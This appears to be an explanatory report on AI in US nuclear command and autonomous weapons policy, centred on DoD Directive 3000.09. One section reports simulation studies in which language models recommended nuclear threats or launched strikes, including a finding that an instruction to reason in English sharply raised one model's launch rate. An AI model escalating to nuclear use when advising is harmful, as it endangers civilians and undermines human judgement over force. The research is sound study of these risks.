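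Guerra also warns that developers must train machine-learning systems on simulations, because these systems learn from examples and there are almost no real examples of nuclear attack. A system trained this way can fail on something its designers did not foresee, such as odd radar reflections from the atmosphere. People can check its output, but that takes up time the system was supposed to save.

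The counterargument is that presidents have never had unfiltered information. Without new AI, they would rely on tired officers and older software under the same time pressure. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by a US defence research organisation, lists giving leaders more time to decide as one of four areas in which AI might reduce nuclear risk. Its findings are less certain for analysis, planning and decision support, where the effect depends on who uses the AI and how. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp revisit their 2024 article, which also found both opportunities and risks.

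If software can assess a warning in one minute instead of four, it does free three minutes. Cotton's statement named the expansion of "Presidential decision space" as an aim of modernisation, so Strategic Command evidently intends the president to have that time. But the published policy does not reserve it for the president. The military could also use it for additional steps before the briefing, or come to expect a faster answer.

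### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A false alarm during the Cold War shows why people need to be able to check a computer's warning against data from the sensors. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran missile warning, displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed data from a test scenario into the live warning system. The military alerted missile crews and sent up fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Meanwhile, officers contacted the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no missiles, and resolved the alarm in about six minutes.

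On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, the predecessor of today's Strategic Command, showed two missiles coming from submarines and then far more. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers again found that the sensors showed no attack. The cause was a faulty computer chip in NORAD's communications equipment. NORAD constantly tested the line by sending messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. It caused another false alarm three days later.

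AI would probably have helped with the second episode. The numbers changed erratically in a way no real attack would produce, and software that looked for inconsistent messages could have flagged them within seconds. Simple error-checking without AI could have done the same.

The 1979 case is less encouraging because people had designed the false data to look like an attack. A modern classifier trained on simulated attacks might well have reported an attack with high confidence, since the data would have closely resembled its training examples. The officers needed another source that the error had not affected, because better analysis of the same data would not have helped.

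The benefit of AI therefore depends on where designers put it. Software that compared each warning with the original sensor readings and alerted officers to any mismatch would have caught both errors, but merging everything into a single assessment could have hidden the mismatch that revealed them. Both designs would keep a human in the loop, and US policy does not distinguish between them. A rule that addressed the objection would require that the people assessing a warning have access to at least one source the software has not processed.

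The episodes do not show that people always catch such errors. They happened in peacetime, when a surprise attack seemed unlikely, and the officers had reason to doubt the warnings on their screens. During a war, the officers might have been more willing to believe the warnings.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't test AI advice in a real nuclear crisis, so they have tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in fictional ones. Three studies from 2026 used different designs and produced results that at first seem to conflict.

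*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest of these studies. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate, and the model recommended one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

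Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Answers matched across all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Part of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

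Also in August, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource, against an opponent that could not retaliate. The model was told that the country's leaders expected to win, and its instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. In every language, five of the models launched in most runs, even when their side was already winning comfortably.

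The others were more hesitant, and for some of them the language made a large difference. In the scenario where it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then added an instruction to write out all its reasoning in English, which would look harmless to most people configuring an advisory system, and the rate rose from 40% to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

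*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) is the oldest of the three studies and has the most alarming headline figure. It had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

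In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times, but two of those were accidents that the simulation imposed on GPT-5.2 after it had chosen something slightly or considerably less extreme. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

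The gap between "95%" and "less than 2%" arises partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, each with about 31 choices by the two sides together. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably arises because Payne's models competed against opponents and could retaliate for earlier moves, whereas each benchmark scenario started with no history.

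### What the simulations can show

The experiments suggest that a staff officer who asked one of these models the same question twice could get a nuclear threat the first time and restraint the second. Tests in calm, open-ended conditions may also not show how a model behaves near a deadline. Consistent advice can still favor nuclear use. In the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

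The three studies cannot show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. None put a human decision-maker between the model and the outcome, so they do not measure whether a president or general would follow the model's advice. They also did not have people answer the same questions for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but it had no nuclear options, so it is weak evidence about nuclear decisions. Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what advisers do, such as asking for more information or consulting allies. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and restrictions, and newer models have since replaced the ones in these studies.

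Of the functions in the table, the results are relevant only to advice and perhaps planning, where a language model might summarise intelligence or draft options. A chatbot's performance in a war game does not show how well software would classify infrared signals from a satellite, because that software is a different technology with different faults.

### How the military certifies nuclear systems

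The armed services already subject nuclear weapons to stricter checks than almost anything else they own. "Nuclear surety" is their name for the combined effort to keep the weapons safe, secure and under control. Pentagon policy sets four general standards. There must be measures to:

- prevent a nuclear explosion if a weapon is in an accident
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without authority
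- prevent inadvertent arming or launch
- keep the weapons physically secure

Under the two-person rule, which serves the second standard, no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical controls. Two authorised people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. Pairing a person with opaque software would not give the same protection, because the rule works only if each can understand what the other is doing.

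Equipment must pass a separate review before it can be used with nuclear weapons. Engineers examine the hardware's design and test how it behaves in accidents and other abnormal conditions. For the most critical software, the Air Force also has a team independent of the developer search for any way the code could contribute to an unauthorised or accidental launch. Changes to a certified system can require a new review. Inspectors regularly visit units to check their equipment, procedures and records.

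This method is poorly suited to machine learning. Reviewers can trace a requirement through ordinary code and, at least for small programs, work out what the code will do with any input. A trained model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical values that nobody wrote by hand. Testers can measure how often the model errs on a sample, but they cannot rule out a rare, dangerous response by reading those values. Retraining the model on new data also changes its behaviour, so the certificate might no longer apply.

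No published nuclear surety standard appears to set criteria specifically for machine learning. The Pentagon's general guidance on testing AI does not explain how a learned model could satisfy the four standards. In practice, the existing rules probably keep such models away from the controls that arm and launch weapons, because a developer would struggle to provide the proof reviewers ask for.

That protection is strongest where the military has shown the least interest in using AI. The four standards apply to the weapons and do not cover whether a warning is true or a list of targets is sensible. A missile could meet all four and still be launched on a valid order that was based on a mistaken assessment.

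### What Directive 3000.09 adds

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not exclude nuclear weapons, so it applies to them in principle. It has little effect on the existing arsenal, however, because a missile that flies to a target chosen by people is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive does not normally require senior review for those.

A nuclear-armed cruise missile that could pick a new target in flight would count as autonomous, so it would need the directive's two rounds of senior approval on top of nuclear certification. These approvals are a real obstacle to such a weapon, though officials could still grant them.

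The directive does little to regulate the functions most relevant to the central objection, because software that interprets warnings, merges intelligence or drafts strike plans is not a weapon system, even if a president relies on it to decide whether to launch.

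## What Directive 3000.09 requires and which weapons it covers

The latest published text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "designed to allow" the people who command and operate them to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

### A duty on design

The words "designed to allow" place the duty on the weapon's developers, who meet it by giving commanders and operators the means to exercise judgement. A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, could satisfy the requirement if its controls let a commander set the search area, the hours of operation and the type of target. A sealed weapon with none of these settings would probably fail. An operator does not have to approve each strike in either case.

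Other paragraphs make the duty more specific. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required only a time limit, and the Pentagon added the area limit in 2023. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

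For weapons that use AI, the 2023 text adds the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. One of them calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It does not specify whether a person or an automatic safeguard must do this, so it does not guarantee that a person can always recall the weapon.

The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, which are the orders that set out when troops may use force. A commander who sent a weapon into a crowded town without considering who was there could therefore violate the directive even if the weapon's designers had complied with it. The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. But these duties do not require a person to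 approve each strike either.

The Pentagon accepts that some attacks will go wrong. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

### Why this is not a ban

The Congressional Research Service concludes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's statements from January 2023 support this. When the Pentagon announced the updated directive, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks said it was committed to "developing and employing" all its weapons responsibly, including those with autonomous functions. She expected the update to help the United States remain a global leader in developing and deploying new systems.

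The directive's flow chart for officials likewise has no step that rejects a weapon because of its type. If a proposed weapon needs senior review, the chart leads to "Do not develop or field the system" only when the reviewers decline to approve it. The Congressional Research Service also notes that senior officials have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. If the directive banned such weapons, officials would have to repeal the ban first.

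Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive prohibits autonomous weapons that target people, although one passage in the 2012 version could easily be mistaken for a ban when read out of context. That passage allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles without senior approval, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". A supervised weapon therefore needed senior approval if it selected people as targets, but not if it intercepted missiles. The 2023 version limits the exemption to "materiel" targets, which means equipment.

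### The classification test

A weapon's category determines whether it normally needs senior approval. Officials can classify one by working through five questions:

1. Is it a weapon system, and is it outside the list of exclusions? If not, the directive does not apply.
2. Once someone has activated the weapon, who selects the target? If the weapon can do so without further human action, it is autonomous.
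3. If a person has made a selection, what exactly did that person select? An individual target or a "specific target group" makes the weapon semi-autonomous. A mere class of target does not.
4. If the weapon is autonomous, can an operator step in and end an attack before it causes unacceptable damage? If so, it is operator-supervised.
5. Does the weapon have more than one mode? If its users intend to use any autonomous mode, officials must treat it as autonomous.

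The third question matters most in borderline cases. The Pentagon defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class does not count, and neither does "a particular model of tank or aircraft". An operator who specifies only a model of tank has therefore described what the weapon should look for but has not selected targets.

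A semi-autonomous weapon may search for, identify and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The operator only has to decide which targets or groups of targets to attack. For example, if software highlights twenty vehicles and the operator selects one to attack, the weapon is still semi-autonomous.

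The two main definitions also overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that has software to choose its own targets, but is always operated with human approval, fits both definitions. The flow chart resolves this overlap by intended use, exempting from senior review a weapon that is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system".

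This gives the armed services a good reason to keep a weapon's autonomous capability and restrict its use by policy. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously, or modify it to operate that way, without the required approval, but it does not require a technical lock to stop them.

### Five cases

If a crew flies an armed drone by remote control, picks out a truck on a video feed and fires a missile at it, the system is at most semi-autonomous because the crew selected the individual target. This is true even if an autopilot does most of the flying.

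A drone's classification can depend on what it does after losing its radio link. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and AI on the drones could adjust their flight paths even after the signal was lost. Continuing towards a target that a person has already selected is semi-autonomous behaviour, but a drone programmed to look for a new target itself when the link failed would have an autonomous mode.

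The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that they would not select new targets if communications failed. The Pentagon left that rule out in 2023. The omission probably matters little for a drone deliberately programmed to select new targets, because such a drone is autonomous by definition. It matters more if a drone selects new targets because of a design mistake. The old rule explicitly covered that case, but a critic would now have to rely on the broader requirements to test weapons and minimise failures.

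A lock-on-after-launch missile is harder to classify. It flies towards an area before its seeker, the sensor in its nose, has detected anything. The seeker then switches on and homes in on an object that matches its settings. No person sees that final step, but the Pentagon classes these missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximise the chance that the only targets in the seeker's view are those an operator selected.

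Suppose a ship fires such a missile at an enemy vessel 100 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile takes almost seven minutes to arrive. A vessel moving at 30 knots could travel about six kilometres in that time, so the crew must predict its position and check for other ships nearby. If a ferry has sailed into the area, the missile might home in on the ferry instead. This would be an unintended engagement, but the missile would not be autonomous, because the crew had selected a particular ship. If the crew instead fired the same missile into a stretch of sea, hoping it would find an enemy ship, the missile would be operating autonomously, because nobody would have selected a target.

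A warship's close-in defence gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, is the last defence against missiles seconds from impact, so it is impractical for a person to select each target. In automatic mode, the gun's radar detects and tracks an approaching object, and its computer fires if the object meets set criteria. The gun is autonomous because the crew activates it but does not select the missile. If sailors can stop it in time, it is also operator-supervised.

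Such a gun normally needs no senior review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships from sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that they target equipment rather than people. People can still be hurt, since an aircraft counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. The exemption therefore deliberately allows a machine to select and attack targets, while a human uses judgement in deciding to turn it on and can turn it off.

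The directive is unusually clear about a loitering munition programmed to find and attack any tank of one model inside a marked area. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so the munition is autonomous, even though a commander chose the model, the area and the time. It would normally need senior review.

That line makes sense because both Russia and Ukraine have used the T-72 tank, so a munition that recognised only the model could attack either army. The commander would have to know that no friendly T-72s were in the area and that the enemy crews had not abandoned their tanks or tried to surrender. Such a weapon could still meet the requirement for human judgement, for instance if the area was small and the commander's information was recent.

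A swarm assigned to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks starts out as semi-autonomous, because a formation is one of the Pentagon's examples of a specific target group. The drones may divide the tanks among themselves and time their attacks without changing the swarm's category. But the classification can become unclear, as in a Just Security example where a brigade launches the swarm 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft detects the formation, and the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive.

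A tank travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could cover about 13 kilometres in those 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 500 square kilometres. The directive does not specify whether the group still exists. One reading is that the operator selected those particular tanks and the swarm may pursue them wherever they go. The other is that the operator selected a formation, which no longer exists once the tanks separate.

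The first reading is reasonable only if the drones can tell the original tanks from others. If they can recognise only the model, they are in practice searching for a class of target, and the case is the same as the loitering munition. A commander could set a small search area and a short time limit to avoid the problem. When the drones reached either limit, the directive would require them to stop or request further input from the operator.

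### What the directive excludes

The Pentagon lists seven kinds of system to which the directive does not apply:

- Cyberspace capabilities: software that chose and sabotaged a power station by hacking its controls would be outside the directive, while a missile that chose the same power station would be covered. The exclusion depends on the means of attack, even if the damage is similar.
- Unarmed platforms: a surveillance drone can find vehicles for other weapons to strike, so it may influence the choice of targets without being covered. Adding a weapon to the drone would bring it within the directive.
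- Unguided munitions: a shell or a simple bomb cannot look for a target after release. An armed drone that decided where to drop such a bomb would still be an autonomous weapon, because the exclusion applies to the bomb and not to the drone.
- Munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser- and wire-guided ones: a person directs the munition towards its target, so there is less need for a rule that preserves human judgement.
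- Mines: these can kill long after the person who laid them has left, without anyone selecting the victim.
- Unexploded ordnance: shells and bombs that failed to go off remain dangerous, but the problem is one of clearance and not of a weapon selecting targets.
- Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems: this leaves out most software that analyses intelligence, plans operations or recommends targets to a person.

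The exclusion for mines is the hardest to reconcile with the directive's purpose, because a mine explodes without further action by an operator. Separate treaties and US policies cover mines, which probably explains the exclusion. But the directive does not define a mine, and some naval mines release a homing torpedo when they detect a submarine. A developer might try to classify a new weapon of that kind as a mine to avoid senior review.

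The exclusion for systems that are not weapons was not in the 2012 version. It changed little in principle, since a directive on weapon systems would not ordinarily cover anything else, but it matters more in practice as software does more of the work before an attack. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system does, but that people still apply it mainly to the drone or munition that delivers the force. CSIS wants the definition to include any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them without further human action.

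The directive's current text may already cover some of that software. If a program selected targets and sent firing orders directly to a group of drones, the program and the drones together would select and engage targets without an operator. It would be odd for the Pentagon to examine the drones but not the program directing them. But if an officer has to approve each recommendation, the software is easier to treat as a separate system outside the directive.

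### Who is not bound

The directive binds the whole Pentagon, including the armed services, the joint commands that direct military operations and the defence agencies. It does not bind the rest of the government, including the CIA, which has carried out drone strikes, and the Department of Homeland Security, which is responsible for border protection and, in peacetime, the Coast Guard. It also does not bind state and local police.

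Because of this gap, an agency outside the Pentagon would not need the directive's senior approvals and could set a different standard for human judgement. Other laws would still restrict how it used an autonomous weapon, and the gap does not mean that any of these bodies has one. A complete US policy on autonomous weapons would therefore need a statute or a presidential order that also covered the other agencies.

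The directive affects companies mainly when they want to sell to the Pentagon. A manufacturer can develop an autonomous weapon with its own money, but the US military cannot put it into service until it has received any approval the directive requires. For exports, the directive refers to the existing controls on arms sales and technology transfers. It does not require a foreign buyer to adopt the American standard of human judgement, so a weapon that US forces use with a human in the loop might operate differently elsewhere.

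### The dispute over "appropriate levels"

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, said one of its aims was to give people inside and outside the Pentagon "a common understanding" of the directive, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The revised text made several boundaries clearer, but it does not define its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", even though its glossary has 17 entries, including "operator", "failure" and "target selection".

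Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, regards the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" as too weak and vague. It wants countries to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. For example, one loitering munition might require an operator to confirm every target, while a similar one lets a commander set only an area and a time limit. The developers of both could claim to have met the directive's standard, and the directive sets no minimum that would disprove either claim.

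The Pentagon argues that a fixed minimum level of human judgment would not make sense for every weapon. A US government paper from August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and argued that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. For example, if sailors had to approve each shot the ship's gun fired at an incoming missile, they might lose the ship before they had finished.

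Another US paper from 2018 argued that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, requiring more human control could make it less safe. But the argument depends on how well the weapon performs where the military uses it, and good results at sea would be little evidence of how it would perform in a city.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example of how much the setting matters. Ray Ramos, a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, describes a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were approaching, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded.

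Ramos thinks that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the information, but that a human should still make the decision. He argues that soldiers in close ground combat must infer what people intend from their behaviour and surroundings. For example, a child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in well-ordered airspace, where there are fewer objects to confuse them.

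His account supports the Pentagon's view that no single level of human judgement suits every setting, but it also suggests that some settings need a firm minimum. A rule could require a person to approve each target in close ground combat while allowing a ship's gun to fire automatically at missiles. The need for flexibility therefore does not by itself justify leaving the standard undefined.

Other areas of law also use flexible standards, such as "reasonable care" for drivers and doctors, but courts publish decisions that show how those standards apply. The Pentagon has provided little comparable guidance. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the department had been "largely unforthcoming" about how the review process applies to specific weapons. Officials may share a clear understanding of "appropriate" that outsiders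 cannot see, or each set of reviewers may interpret the word differently.

Replacing the phrase with "meaningful human control", which Just Security considers equally ambiguous, would not necessarily solve this. "Control" suggests that a person can still direct or stop the weapon after launch, whereas someone can exercise judgement entirely before launch. But governments would still have to decide how much control was meaningful, and whether a ship's gun in automatic mode met the standard.

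The US wording is vague but not unusual, and governments have not agreed on a single wording for the human role. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain's formal rule requires "appropriate human oversight", although its wider defence policy also refers to meaningful human control.

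Just Security proposes a more limited change, tightening the directive's definitions instead of rewriting it completely. It says the Pentagon should start with "specific target group". It also calls on the Pentagon to explain how the directive's categories apply to "agentic warfare", the company Scale AI's term for AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The Pentagon could do both in the update that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

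The first of these changes would be fairly easy to make. The Pentagon could state, for example, that a group no longer counts as specific when its members scatter or when the information about them is more than a certain number of minutes old. The swarm would then have to stop or get a new selection from an operator. This would make it harder to avoid senior review by describing a broad search for targets as an attack on one group. It would not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" or change anything for weapons that are already clearly autonomous.

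## Approval before development and before fielding

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding, unless the directive exempts it. War on the Rocks points out that this review is in addition to the usual checks for all weapon systems, so a weapon that passes it must still meet the ordinary rules on safety, testing and purchasing.

### The two decisions

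Suppose the Army wanted a loitering munition that searches a marked area for one model of tank. The Secretary of the Army would have to submit it for approval, because the Department of Defense gives that duty to the heads of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of the defence agencies. The request would go to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, for the attention of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

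Three officials must approve a weapon at each stage, and any one of them can stop it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior military officer, take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing and maintenance, joins them before fielding. The directive sets no deadline for a decision.

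The officials must verify seven points at each stage. Five subjects come up both times, and each stage also has two of its own.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and its training allow this, and allow careful, lawful use |
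| Time and area | The weapon will finish an attack within the intended limits, or else stop or get more input | No separate check |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for this risk | No separate check |
| Safety and security | The design limits the chance and consequences of failure | Protections are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
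| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and doctrine | No separate check | Operators and commanders have and use adequate guidance on the weapon's abilities and limits |
| Controls | No separate check | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the weapon's status and switch functions on and off |
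| Use of AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | The use of AI will follow those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The officials mostly examine a design and plans before development, but before fielding they need evidence that the finished weapon works and that its users know how to handle it.

The limits on time and area still apply at fielding, because they are also in the directive's general design rules. But the officials who approve fielding have no separate instruction to verify them. If the tank-hunting munition strayed outside its area during trials, the officials would have to raise the problem under the requirements for testing or human judgement.

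None of the 14 checks sets a maximum error rate. The standard for testing depends on how serious an unintended attack would be, so the officials can require stricter testing for a large missile than for a small drone. They do not have to consider whether a weapon with a human selecting the targets could do the same job, so their approval does not show that the military needed the weapon to be autonomous.

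### The working group

The three officials run large organisations and are unlikely to examine software themselves, so the 2023 directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support them. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the Pentagon's general counsel, its chief AI officer, its director of operational testing and four parts of the Joint Staff. They must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces, which excludes contractors' representatives.

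The group has no vote, but it helps the senior officials consider the department's various interests. A service can also ask the group for early advice on whether a weapon needs review or what problems a review might raise.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 directive had required a review without explaining how to start one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure might encourage commanders and project managers to propose autonomous weapons. A clearer procedure could plausibly make the review harder to ignore while also removing a reason to avoid such projects.

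### The legal review

Lawyers examine every weapon the directive covers, whether or not it needs senior review. The armed services must arrange a legal review when they intend to acquire or modify a weapon. The review must address all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Military lawyers generally ask whether a treaty prohibits the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at lawful targets.

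For weapons that need senior review, lawyers complete a preliminary legal review before formal development, when the design is still fairly cheap to change, and another before fielding, when they can consider test results. They coordinate both reviews with the Pentagon's general counsel.

Even after a favourable legal review, an attack with the weapon can be unlawful, because commanders must still follow the law of war whenever they use it. If the review is unfavourable, the project should end, because the services may support only weapons consistent with the law.

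### The four exemptions

The directive exempts a weapon from senior review if the military intends to use it in one of these ways:

1. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.
2. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is exempt if it selects and engages materiel targets for local defence against attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks". It must be defending either a fixed installation with personnel or a platform with people on board. The defence can be networked, and the weapon does not have to be at the installation it protects.
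3. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is exempt if it selects and engages materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
4. An autonomous weapon is exempt if it applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, in accordance with the Pentagon's separate directive on non-lethal weapons. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example.

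The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only materiel targets, so an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets always needs senior review. A supervised gun defending a base could shoot down incoming rockets without that review, but it would need both approvals if it also picked out intruders and fired at them. If a guard selected each intruder, the gun would be semi-autonomous and exempt. Even a non-lethal weapon, such as a device that drives back a crowd with a painful beam of heat, would need review if it selected the people itself.

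The Pentagon does not explain the distinction, but there is a reasonable case for it. Incoming missiles leave little time for a human decision and are fairly easy to recognise, but sensors cannot easily tell an attacker from a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, is potentially the widest. It does not require a sudden or overwhelming attack. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He gave the example of a robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory, with an autonomous cannon to defend itself. If the robot wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval. An operator would still have to supervise the cannon, but the directive does not require the vehicle to be somewhere safe or to retreat before it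 fires.

Networked defence creates a similar problem. Scharre pointed out that the 2023 text allows a weapon to defend an installation from a different location. If the network failed, the supervisor might be unable to see what was happening or stop the weapon. The directive defines operator supervision by what the weapon is designed to allow, so a broken link would not clearly change its category. Breaking Defense noted that such a weapon could save lives if an enemy jammed the network before a missile attack, but could also fire because of a technical fault, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

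Exempt weapons still go through the normal acquisition process. Officials must record why each one is exempt before formal development and again before fielding. The working group gives its opinion only if the service asks for it. A service could therefore misclassify a weapon without the senior reviewers knowing, although the written record would help an auditor find the mistake later.

### When an approved weapon needs another review

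The Pentagon does not have to repeat the review for every new version of a weapon. A modified version needs two new approvals only if it differs substantially from the approved one in at least one of five respects, and the difference takes it outside the scope of the earlier approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments in which the military means to use it
- its intended targets
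- the countermeasures it is likely to face

An existing weapon that becomes autonomous through a modification, such as a software update, also needs review, unless it fits one of the exemptions.

This test works well for a new warhead or a new type of target, but less well for machine learning. Engineers may retrain target-recognition software every few weeks, and each update may change its behaviour only slightly. If each monthly update changed the software's answers on 2% of a fixed set of test images, after a year its answers could differ from the approved version's on more than a fifth of them, although no single update had looked substantial.

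The directive provides a way to deal with this, because it compares the modified weapon with the one officials approved, not with last month's version. But somebody has to keep the approved software and measure the accumulated difference. The directive does not specify how large a difference is "substantial", or who decides.

Before fielding, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible because an enemy may introduce a new decoy or jammer within weeks. But quick reprogramming also makes frequent changes more likely, and after each change it may be unclear whether the approval still applies. A broad approval could cover a planned range of updates, but officials would then be accepting software that did not yet exist.

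A weapon can also become less reliable without any change to its code. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that machine-learning systems can fail unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. Its example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. The operator might get no warning, because the software could report the same confidence when it is wrong.

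If the Army rebuilt its tank-hunting munition for a new region, a substantial difference in environment could trigger a new review. It is less clear whether a commander who took the munition there unmodified would need one, because the directive refers to variants and "modified versions". Other paragraphs partly address this by requiring commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval, and requiring the service that owns it to monitor whether changed conditions call for more tests.

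These retesting requirements are separate from senior review and can apply to much smaller changes. An update might therefore go through new safety tests, and perhaps a new legal review, without returning to the three senior officials.

### Prototypes and experiments

The armed services can build and test an autonomous prototype without senior approval, because the first senior review is due only before formal development. For the largest programmes, formal development starts at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product it expects to buy. For other programmes, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the work of maturing the technology and reducing its risks.

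Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive did not cover science and technology work. Breaking Defense explained that such work includes laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments. At the time, it included some of the most advanced autonomous projects, such as the Air Force's drones for flying alongside crewed fighters and the Navy's experimental uncrewed ships. Project Whiplash, a more recent effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, may also fall into this category. Just Security says the project could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon.

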